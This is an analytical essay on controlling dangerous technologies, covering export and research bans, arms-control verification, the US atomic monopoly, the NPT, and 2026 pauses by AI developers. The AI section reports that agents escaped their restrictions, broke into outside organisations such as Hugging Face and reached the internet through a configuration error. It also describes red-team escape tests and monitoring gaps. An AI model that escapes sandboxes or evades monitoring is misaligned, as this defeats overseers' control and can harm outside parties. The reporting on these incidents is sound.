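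Secrecy can slow a technology's spread. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1952 lets the US government forbid inventors to disclose their patent applications if disclosure could harm national security. Sandberg thinks these orders have kept technologies out of the public domain. The orders also reduced later invention in the same areas, even after officials lifted them. But they can't stop a foreign inventor with the same idea from disclosing it, unless that inventor's country has agreed to similar rules.

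Strong demand also makes a technology harder to control, because it keeps producing new people who are willing to break the rules. Despite decades of effort against recreational drugs, people still make and use them almost everywhere. Criminals have even developed "designer" drugs that fall outside the legal definitions and a new way to synthesise fentanyl. The drug laws did, however, drastically reduce scientific research on the substances. Sandberg concludes that bans in general affect research and commerce more than they affect the technology itself, since scientists depend on grants and reputation and companies fear lawsuits, while criminals are already breaking the law. A ban is therefore useful against a weapon that only a well-funded laboratory could develop, but if a criminal could make the weapon, a ban might mainly discourage the people studying how to defend against it.

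A technology is also easier to control when only a few organizations have to cooperate. In 2006 the US Congress passed a law against online gambling that left the gambling legal but stopped American banks and credit card companies from processing payments to the sites. Gamblers could get around it, but no large market aimed at Americans grew up. Congress needed the cooperation only of payment companies it already regulated, rather than of millions of gamblers or of websites abroad. Similarly, in 1940 Gregory Breit was able to approach the editors of physics journals instead of every laboratory.

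### When bans work

Sandberg draws three conditions from his historical cases. Bans can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure or its use is obvious, when few people want it, and when there is a single point of decision and enforcement. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology in small, cheap places that are hard to monitor, when the incentives to get it are strong, and when there are many regulators, developers or customers. He doesn't explain how to weigh these conditions when they conflict, but three of his cases give some idea.

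In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of strong encryption because officials worried about criminals and national security. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Under rules from 1996, companies could export encryption of any strength if it included a way to recover the key. Without one, they could export only fairly weak products, and only temporarily.

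All three conditions made encryption harder to control. Encryption is mathematics and computer code, which anyone can copy, and the growth of trade on the Internet made businesses want it. Decisions were also spread across institutions. Members of Congress introduced rival bills, and the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* also describes court challenges to the rules under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Foreign companies could write their own encryption products. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, June 1999) found that this development was continuing and had spread to additional countries. The government simplified the rules in January 2000. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* says the government kept a review before sale, reporting after export and the power to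 examine sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, armed forces and "nations of concern".

The controls still had some effect while they lasted. *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* (1999), a survey by the civil-liberties campaigners GILC, called export controls the most powerful obstacle to the development and free flow of encryption. GILC opposed the controls, so it had a reason to stress the damage, but a delay of a few years is believable. One government could apparently slow the spread of encryption but not prevent it.

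After scientists cloned Dolly the sheep, most countries condemned and banned human reproductive cloning. Sandberg attributes the ban's apparent success to very low demand. No single authority enforces the ban worldwide, and cloning a person needs nothing on the scale of a uranium enrichment plant. Low demand therefore seems to have been enough without other favourable conditions, in which case the ban itself may have done very little.

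The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is harder to judge. Blinded soldiers are evidence that the weapon was used, which makes it easier to control. But no single body makes the decision, since each state chooses whether to join and obey. Sandberg finds that interest in such weapons now appears low, but the International Committee of the Red Cross wrote at the time that their production and spread had "appeared imminent". If that was right, states gave up something they were about to acquire. They may have found this easier because the protocol left them free to build lasers that dazzle.

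In these three cases, weak demand looks more important than a single point of decision, which neither of the successful bans had. But Sandberg derived his conditions from the same cases, so this isn't an independent test. A proper test would score a technology before anyone knew how its ban would turn out.

### Telling military from civilian uses

States that agree to limit their weapons need a way to check that the others comply. Dual-use technology makes this difficult, but almost all technology is dual-use to some degree, so the label alone can't explain why some agreements succeed and others fail. The political scientists Vaynman and Volpe (2023) propose two variables instead.

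Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, whether the military and civilian versions need different production methods, where and how people deploy them, and how fast someone could convert one into the other. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. It tends to be high when the technology has many uses and each additional unit is cheap.

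Inspectors have to look more closely when distinguishability is low, and they learn more that has nothing to do with the agreement when integration is high. Suppose two states ban armed drones. An inspector who visits a civilian drone factory to check that it isn't making armed ones could also learn about the country's capacity to build other military drones, and about valuable commercial designs. Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of low distinguishability and high integration the "dead zone", because states need the most inspection where it is riskiest for them.

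| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **High distinguishability** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: limits with few obstacles from dual use | Warships and aircraft: limits checked by spying or by restricted inspections |
| **Low distinguishability** | Nuclear technology: limits with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970: almost no limits |

To test this, they classified 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. Some technologies changed category over time, which brought the total to 29 cases. They checked these cases against every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. Five cases fell in the dead zone: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. The only agreement covering any of these five was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification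 problems.

Space technology is the most persuasive example, because negotiations to limit it began to fail as it became more widely used and its military and civilian uses became harder to tell apart. In the 1960s American intelligence analysts thought they could tell a scientific satellite from one carrying a nuclear weapon, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned such weapons from orbit without any inspections. In the 1970s spacecraft became more versatile, and armies and businesses came to rely on them. A craft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. When the superpowers discussed banning anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that the shuttle was civilian but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to verify this. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989. In 1984 the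 Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban and that inspections could reveal too much.

Nuclear technology shows that low distinguishability between civilian and military uses does not by itself make a technology impossible to control. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, but inspectors who visit it learn little about the country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets about nuclear technology, but they raised no wider military objection. They also saw that inspections could convince Moscow that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb.

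The evidence is limited because Vaynman and Volpe did the classification themselves and there are only five cases. They also count the Biological Weapons Convention as support for their theory because compliance is so hard to verify, although a sceptic could count it as an agreement that shouldn't exist under the theory.

The history of missile limits is also disputed. The superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but agreed on limits in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit satellite photography, which let each side count the other's missiles. Vaynman and Volpe put more weight on the missiles' move into hardened silos, which looked nothing like the launch pads for civilian rockets. Vaynman co-wrote both accounts, and they are partly compatible, since photographs help only if missile sites look different from civilian launch sites.

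Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall in the dead zone, because its purpose is hidden in code and many other systems will use it. They suggest that states agree on how they may use such technologies rather than on who may possess them. They acknowledge that others could then respond only after a violation has done its damage, but with an engineered pathogen that would be too late.

### Why honest states refuse inspectors

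Coe and Vaynman ask why arms control is rare. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, and rivals that cut back together could save money without changing the balance between them. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat, but Coe and Vaynman ask why states don't prove their honesty by letting inspectors go wherever they like.

Their answer is that inspectors learn other things along the way. A visit to confirm that a base holds no banned missiles may also show how to attack the base. Coe and Vaynman build this into a model in which one state might arm and another monitors it. When the monitoring state can't see enough from outside, the two can reach an agreement only if

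least monitoring that deters cheating ≤ most monitoring that is safe for the inspected state

In the model, more inspection is needed to deter cheating when cheating would be quick or very rewarding. A state will accept less inspection when it keeps other secrets close to the weapons. If inspectors could learn only whether the state was cheating, there would be no upper limit on the inspection it would accept, and the two states would always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat.

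In an example with invented numbers, state B would gain 40 by cheating on an agreement undetected and lose 10 if caught. B complies only if the chance of detection is at least 80 percent, where the expected loss (0.8 × 10) equals the expected gain (0.2 × 40). Each ten percentage points of detection also give state A enough information about B's defences to add 1 to the value of an attack, while keeping the agreement is worth 6 to A. Above 60 percent, A would rather attack, so B can't safely allow more. A needs 80 percent and B can offer only 60, so they don't reach an agreement, although both would be better off with one. If a new instrument reduced what A learns by a third, B's limit would rise to 90 percent, and any level from 80 to 90 percent would work.

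The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 eliminated American and Soviet land-based missiles of intermediate range. The missiles travelled on mobile launchers, so satellites could not track them reliably. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections, then realised that it could not accept them on its own territory. It later proposed giving inspectors access to one production facility, where a sensor could recognise a banned missile leaving the plant without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders had concluded that inspections would embarrass their generals more than they would weaken the country.

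In Iraq, nobody found such a compromise. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its work on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The palaces he lived in were large enough to hide weapons work, and the office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. The United States was backing attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took his resistance as a sign that he was hiding weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

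Coe and Vaynman conclude that the war would not have happened without the conflict between transparency and security. This conclusion depends on their view that the United States wanted to remove Saddam largely because of his weapons programmes. If American leaders had other strong reasons to remove him, they might have gone to war even with perfect inspections.

A state may also want to hide weakness. In the early 1930s Britain resisted inspections of its forces partly because they would show how few supplies it had, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". If France had learned of the shortage, it might have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

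The arms races that Coe and Vaynman examine account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. This makes the cases important, but the figure doesn't measure how much of that spending better inspections could have prevented.

Coe and Vaynman identify three things that should make agreements easier: inspectors from a neutral third party, better remote sensors, and more open societies, which have fewer secrets to protect. The Iraqi case shows that a rival can infiltrate the neutral party. Because some societies are more open than others, the same technology can be harder to control in one country than in another. This is a particular problem for global control, because the two limits have to be compatible in every country that could build the weapon, so a single very secretive state may be enough to prevent an agreement.

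### Bans on weapons that nobody wanted

History makes control look easier than it is if the successful bans mostly concern things that few people wanted. Such bans are easier to agree on and keep, so they are overrepresented among the successes. Bans on human cloning are one example. Another is the 1977 convention against using changes to the weather or environment as a weapon. States gave up almost nothing by complying with it, because the American military's attempts to seed clouds during the Vietnam War had proved unreliable and, as Sandberg notes, nobody has made weather control militarily useful since.

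Trager thinks it also helped the chemical and biological weapons treaties that some powerful countries considered these weapons less effective than others they had. In general, he writes, "arms control does not happen when it limits the power of the powerful." He contrasts those treaties with the talks on lethal autonomous weapons, which many states expect to be very useful. After eight years of talks, governments meeting in December 2021 barely managed to agree on ten more days of discussion.

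Trager's rule is too strong. The great powers wanted battleships in 1922, but they agreed to limit them, and the limits held down competition in large warships until the mid-1930s. The superpowers had already deployed many of the missiles that they scrapped under the 1987 treaty. In both cases the limits applied to rivals as well, and each side could check the other's compliance. Powerful states will apparently give up weapons they want on those terms. These agreements are better evidence of what control can achieve than bans on weapons that states didn't want.

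A ban can also look less effective than it was if it made a weapon so disgraceful that people no longer want it. Trager observes that a scientist could not now admit to working on biological weapons, and suspects that without the treaty, leaders who like to frighten their enemies and their own citizens would have used such weapons more. Historians judging whether a ban worked therefore need evidence of demand from before it began, such as budgets, prototypes or military plans. The Red Cross's warning about blinding lasers is evidence of this kind, though it came from an organisation that was celebrating the ban.

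## Control by one actor: the American atomic monopoly and AI developers' own pauses

The atomic bomb is a harder test of control than human cloning or weather warfare because several governments wanted one before anyone knew whether it would work. Only the United States had the bomb from its first test in July 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949, and it tried to keep its monopoly. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, two American frontier developers (companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached), attempted a more modest kind of control when each held back part of its own work.

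### What one actor can do alone

A single actor can move quickly. Since August 2026, OpenAI has expected staff to pause an AI agent's activity if its monitoring system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Talks between governments on autonomous weapons, by contrast, have gone on for years.

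A single actor also doesn't have to bargain with anyone. No holdout can demand a weaker limit, and the actor doesn't have to admit a rival's inspectors, a requirement that Coe and Vaynman found to be a major obstacle to arms control. The actor also knows its own system best. A developer can read the full record of a failed safety test, change the training and rerun the test while an outside regulator is still requesting the documents.

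But these advantages apply only to the actor's own work. How much time a lone pause gains for the world depends on how far ahead the actor is. Suppose it leads its nearest rival by L weeks and pauses for T weeks, while the rival carries on at the same speed. The pause then delays the next dangerous capability, wherever in the world it first appears, by this many weeks:

delay = min(T, L)

If a developer is 12 weeks ahead of its nearest rival, a 6-week pause delays the capability by 6 weeks. A 26-week pause delays it by only 12, because the rival gets there first. In practice, the rival might slow down too if it has been copying the leader, or it might speed up because it sees a chance to take the lead.

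A leak can shorten one actor's lead over the others. Keeping a technology secret is a weakest-link task even inside one organisation, because any one person who understands the technology can pass it on.

An actor that alone controls a technology decides what counts as safe and when to resume after a pause, and it usually profits from deciding that continuing is safe. Having one decision-maker removes the unilateralist's curse only while nobody else can act.

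### The secret and the ore

The United States relied on secrecy and on control of uranium. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, a civilian commission owned the country's fissile material and the plants that made it, and information about bomb-making was secret by default. Anyone who passed it on intending to harm the United States could face the death penalty. The act also ended most nuclear cooperation with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb. This secrecy helped push Britain into a separate programme, and it tested its own bomb in 1952.

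In 1944 the American and British governments created the Combined Development Trust to buy uranium abroad, especially the exceptionally rich ore of the Belgian Congo. Its chairman was General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb project and believed that the Soviet Union had little usable ore. If he had been right, contracts with mine owners might have delayed a Soviet bomb for a long time.

Officials disagreed about how long the lead would last. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who supervised the project for the government, told the Secretary of War that any country with good scientific and technical resources could catch up in three or four years. Groves said it could take up to twenty. He gave more weight to ore and the state of Soviet industry, while Bush and Conant assumed that able scientists elsewhere would find the same answers.

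Bush and Conant were nearly right, but later official estimates were more optimistic. In 1948 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most likely have a bomb by mid-1953, and by mid-1950 at the earliest. It repeated those dates on 20 September 1949, three weeks after the first Soviet test. An American aircraft had already collected radioactive debris from that test while flying over the Pacific, and President Truman announced the news on 23 September. The United States had misjudged how long its lead would last, which an actor needs to know if it plans to use a lead to gain time.

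Spies helped end the monopoly. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist there, also passed on secrets. The first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki.

Soviet scientists could have built a bomb without the spies, though not as soon. Their own design, tested in 1951, was lighter than the copy and considerably more powerful. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway estimates that they could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence about the American one. On that estimate, perfect secrecy would have prolonged the monopoly by two or three years. Soviet scientists had already learned the most useful fact, that a bomb would work, from the bombing of Hiroshima.

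The attempt to monopolize uranium ore achieved less. Soviet forces found more than 100 tons of uranium compounds in Germany in 1945, and the Soviet government then developed mines in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Central Asia. Much of this ore was poor, but the Soviet government wanted a bomb badly enough to use it and had forced labour to mine it. Buying the best deposits made a Soviet bomb more expensive but did not prevent it.

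### Why the United States did not enforce its monopoly

Secrecy could only delay a Soviet bomb. To prevent one, the United States would have had to become the kind of enforcer Hobbes described, and some people wanted it to. Groves wrote in early 1946 that a truly realistic country would not let any state it didn't fully trust possess atomic weapons, and would destroy that state's capacity to make them. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued in the years after the war that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of atomic energy. The Soviet government had resisted such control when the United States proposed it in the Baruch Plan.

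Vague threats had little effect. Secretary of State James Byrnes went to a conference in London in September 1945 hoping that the bomb would make Soviet negotiators more accommodating. Soviet foreign minister Vyacheslav Molotov joked about whether Byrnes had an atomic bomb in his pocket, and the conference ended without agreement.

At first, the United States had little ability to carry out an explicit threat. It had nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 a year later and about 50 in mid-1948, and a team of 39 men needed more than two days to assemble one. In May 1949 a military committee under Hubert Harmon, an Air Force general, assessed the plan for an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. The committee expected as many as 2.7 million deaths and the loss of 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industrial capacity, but it did not expect the attack alone to bring surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing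 into western Europe. American intelligence also knew too little about Soviet atomic sites for the United States to rely on destroying only those.

Officials also objected to preventive war on moral and political grounds. NSC-68, a strategy review written for Truman in April 1950, rejected a surprise attack partly because many Americans would find it repugnant and partly because it probably wouldn't make the Soviet government give in. When the idea came up again that summer, Truman called preventive war "the weapon of dictators", and the Air Force suspended a general who had spoken in favour of it. It is hard to say which objection was decisive, because such a war never looked easy with the forces Truman had.

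The United States restrained itself. After Nagasaki, Truman ordered that nobody drop another atomic bomb without his express authority. He kept the stockpile in civilian custody and did not use it when the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948. No other state could have forced him to do this. For four years one government controlled how atomic weapons were used, but it could not prevent other states from acquiring them.

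### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a monopoly, and neither can forbid a rival to build anything. But they can limit their own work, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised early on to do so.

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted AI models into levels by how dangerous their capabilities were and set out the safeguards each level needed. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, the company committed to pausing development and deployment, whatever its competitors were doing, if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

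On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a new version. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. No incident prompted the change, and it has no end date. According to GovAI, Anthropic's main justification was a collective action problem, because the risk of catastrophe depends on what all frontier developers do and a company that slowed down alone would fall behind.

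The formula above supports part of this argument, since a company with no lead delays nothing by stopping, at least if its rivals carry on as before. But the new policy also removes the promise to stop when several companies are level, which is when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. A company in that position could still avoid adding one more dangerous model to the world, even if it couldn't keep the others from building theirs.

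Anthropic had dropped a commitment before. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth safety level by the time its models reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections without fully defining the fourth level. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that its current one did define the capability thresholds for the fourth level. The detailed "warning sign evaluations" that it had also promised were missing. Anthropic could make each of these revisions without anyone else's permission.

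### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

The pauses later in 2026 came after AI agents being trained or tested at several companies got past their restrictions. In some cases the agents had broken into the computers of outside organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face in July.

OpenAI announced in August that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. Help Net Security attributes the pause to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's safety framework. The pause lasted two weeks, but OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, as it later reported in "Path to Astra".

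During these weeks OpenAI also stopped many research tasks in which models could run code or reach the internet. It let them resume only after checking them individually or moving them to more secure systems. OpenAI said meeting the new standards had caused significant costs and delays to frontier research. Monitoring alone adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing power used by the monitored activity. OpenAI did not estimate how far it had fallen back relative to competitors.

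In September one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company paused again, this time stopping all training of its most capable models. Business Standard reports that OpenAI also paused most evaluation of those models and said the pause hurt it competitively, again without giving a figure.

OpenAI ended its September pause by resuming training on 1 October and disclosed this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying the pause lasted 11 days, so it must have begun around 20 September.

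OpenAI used the pause to have teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in widely used software and mistakes in the company's services, and some escaped and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and cut off internet access before ending the pause. This test shows what an actor with direct knowledge of its system can do, since no outside inspector could have run it without the company's help.

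It also shows why an outside check is useful. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported in October that an earlier review had found several other weaknesses at OpenAI, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times.

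OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to its flagship model that was due for public release in October. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* dates the decision to 28 September and attributes it to safety concerns among OpenAI's researchers. The company said it had to weigh the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. Because the decision applied only to the release, the return to training three days later did not reverse it. KTVU gives no new release date or cost estimate.

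### Anthropic's announcement of 30 November

Anthropic says no incident prompted its delay. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company would put off pre-training, the first and broadest stage of training, for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that his reason was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety." Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that he could extend the delay if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January.

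Anthropic's delay covers one large training run. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* adds that smaller research projects are continuing and that Anthropic has limited the internal use of one model while testing it. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company has also paused the general release of new frontier models.

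Anthropic is using the delay mainly for security and for alignment, the work of making models behave as people intend. Mathur writes in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that more than 100 additional employees are moving to such projects, and that the company has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It has also built restricted computing clusters to make its model weights, the trained numbers that determine how a model works, harder to steal. If this works, it will protect Anthropic's lead much as secrecy was meant to protect the American lead in atomic weapons.

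A separate measure addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. The wait gives researchers time to study the new model before it helps build the next one. Safety work is exempt. Amodei calls the measure an experiment and wants Congress to require a longer wait of every developer.

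Amodei called the six-week delay substantial and spoke of "costly delays" in releasing models. Mathur reports Amodei's estimate that leading American companies are often only a few months apart, while Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind. If "a few months" means three, six weeks is almost half of any lead Anthropic has over its nearest American rival. The delay is between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over Chinese developers.

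Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a software developer's blog, argues that outsiders can't verify the delay, because none of them saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. It adds that the pause lasts until Anthropic is satisfied, and "Anthropic decides what satisfied means." I think the first complaint is overstated, for a reason the post itself gives. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, filed on 26 October, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. The second complaint seems right to me, because Anthropic alone judges whether the security work is good enough, and nobody can make it wait until February.

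It is also unclear how much the delay hurt Anthropic. The company had released new versions of its leading models on 9 November, and its shares rose about 7 percent on the morning of the announcement. The blog concedes that funds had to buy the shares that day for an unrelated reason, so the rise doesn't prove that investors thought the delay would do no harm. An earlier case is better evidence. Anthropic held back a model called Mythos from February to June, and Amodei later wrote that this had probably given up much of its several-month lead.

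### Whether rivals follow a leader's example

A lone actor can restrain itself, but Truman's orders did not slow the Soviet programme, and OpenAI's pause did not bind Anthropic. OpenAI stopped training around 20 September. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei had published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. Anthropic had presumably finished the model before OpenAI's pause, so the release isn't evidence that it sped up to take advantage, but it did not wait. Google didn't either, if *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) is correct that it released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Freedom Bunker, the site that published the piece, is hostile to Amodei's proposals.

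The two cases differ most in the size of the lead. The United States was four years ahead and could have stopped building bombs for a year or two without losing first place, but it chose to build more. The AI companies did pause, but their leads were only months long, so they could gain very little time for anyone else.

A pause can lead a rival to speed up. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a model, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, of a race between two players. In one of its four outcomes, "Subversion", the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to overtake it. In the model, this stops when the laggard comes to fear a catastrophe more, but cutting off the laggard's supply of chips is not enough to stop it.

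Amodei replies that a leader's restraint can set a norm, a process he calls a "Race to the Top". When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to mention it to the companies they turned down. He claims that once a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes exert similar pressure. He grants that the method works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

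There is some evidence for this. After Anthropic published its scaling policy in 2023, other leading AI companies published their own versions, according to Obsolete. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access. OpenAI soon made the same commitment. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The heads of xAI and Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

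It is harder to show that Anthropic's example caused all this. The Hugging Face incident had alarmed the whole industry, and Altman said that pacing had already been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI in the weeks before. OpenAI's August pause came before either of Amodei's essays on pacing. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi also raises a doubt about the recruits, because people who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices, and its competitors may get a false impression of how much those practices matter. He also objects that Anthropic encourages others to race by racing to build superintelligence to lead on safety.

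The practices that spread also required companies to give up fairly little. Publishing a policy or admitting a few evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than leaving a model untrained, and even then a company may not do everything it promised. Zvi finds that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators an employee's full access, because both have intellectual property to protect, an obstacle that arms inspectors also met.

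A leader can also weaken the norm it set. When Anthropic gave up its unconditional pledge in February, it signaled to every other developer that even the company most willing to make such a promise couldn't keep it. Its lobbying may also weaken the norm. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a group that works on AI law, says in Common Dreams (2026) that the only federal bill Anthropic has supported would have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models. Amodei says he now intends to make strong legislation one of his top priorities.

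Both companies seem to accept that setting an example is not enough. Business Standard reports that on the day Amodei announced Anthropic's delay, OpenAI called for common standards so that companies that take longer over safety don't lose out to faster competitors. But Alberto writes that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown after the September essay, and that China's leader, Xi Jinping, called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook".

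The United States faced the same question about setting an example just after its monopoly ended. In October 1949 most of the scientists on the Atomic Energy Commission's advisory committee recommended against developing the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon, and hoped that American restraint would set an example to others. Truman approved its development in January 1950. Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, later wrote that Stalin's government would have seen American restraint as a trick, stupidity or weakness. He may have been wrong, since nobody tried restraint. But Stalin didn't compete with the United States for staff or customers, and nearly all the pressure in Amodei's account comes from people who can choose between companies.

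## Control by a group of institutions: nuclear suppliers and biological researchers

Truman could restrain the American nuclear programme but not the Soviet one, because the Soviet government had able scientists and found its own ore. Most countries that later considered building a bomb needed reactors, fuel, precision machinery or military protection from abroad, and only a handful of states could supply them. Since the late 1960s those states have used this dependence to slow the spread of nuclear weapons. Biologists have similarly tried to restrain certain experiments through research funding and scientific journals.

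### The bargain of 1968

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It divides its members by date. Any state that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 counts as a nuclear-weapon state, which covers the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All others join as non-nuclear-weapon states. The members exchange four promises:

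- The five nuclear-weapon states will not hand nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states to make them.
- The other members will not make or acquire such weapons, and will let inspectors check their nuclear material.
- Everyone keeps the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and members that have it will help the rest to use it.
- Everyone will negotiate in good faith to end the arms race and to disarm. The treaty sets no deadline.

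A member can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

The deal is unequal, but a country without the bomb still benefits from it. In the preamble to the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), the parties stated their belief that proliferation "would seriously enhance the danger of nuclear war". Many governments would want a bomb only if a neighbour had one, so they give up little by joining and get evidence that the neighbour isn't building one.

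The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members, nearly all the world's states, according to Outlook India's *UN Nuclear Treaty Conference Ends Without Consensus*, but a much smaller group makes it work. A few suppliers decide who can buy nuclear equipment, a few military powers offer protection, and the UN Security Council decides on punishment. If the treaty rested on promises alone, any member could undo it by breaking its word, but the suppliers can restrain some states that would like to do so.

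### Counting the material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks the promises of the non-nuclear members. Its inspectors audit nuclear material much as accountants audit cash. The operator of a plant records everything that enters and leaves, and from time to time measures what is there. The inspectors check the records and measurements, and calculate

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

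Suppose a plant starts the period with 120 kg of plutonium, receives 80 kg and ships 70 kg. It should have 130 kg left. If the inspectors find only 127 kg, 3 kg are unaccounted for. That would be unremarkable if measurement errors often came to 3 kg, but worrying if they rarely exceeded 1 kg.

The IAEA calls the amount of nuclear material from which somebody could make a first bomb a "significant quantity". This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 (the isotope that sustains a chain reaction) in highly enriched uranium. If that much nearly weapon-ready material goes missing, inspectors aim to detect the loss within about a month.

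Accounting alone can't achieve this at a large plant. If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. So inspectors also use cameras, seals, samples and more frequent stocktaking.

Accounting also can't find material that a government never declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had secretly worked on enrichment, partly at a site they visited regularly. In 1997 the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. In 2024 the IAEA applied its checks, called safeguards, in 190 states. Of these, 182 had agreements covering all their nuclear material, and 137 of those also had the protocol in force. The agency concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in only 75 of the 137.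 For another 61, it could conclude this only for the declared material. The European Union's diplomatic service, the EEAS, describes the evaluation of such states as still under way, and the narrower conclusion doesn't mean that the IAEA suspected them.

The states with the greatest nuclear capabilities have the most say over enforcing nuclear rules. The IAEA cannot punish violators itself. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) explains that IAEA inspectors report to a board of 35 states, which can refer a violator to the Security Council. The council can then impose sanctions or authorise force. The board reserves 13 seats for countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the five nuclear-weapon states each hold a veto on the council.

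### Suppliers and protectors

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor. Canada had supplied the reactor and the United States had supplied its heavy water, both for peaceful purposes. India had never joined the NPT, so the test did not violate it, but the suppliers saw that they had helped build a bomb.

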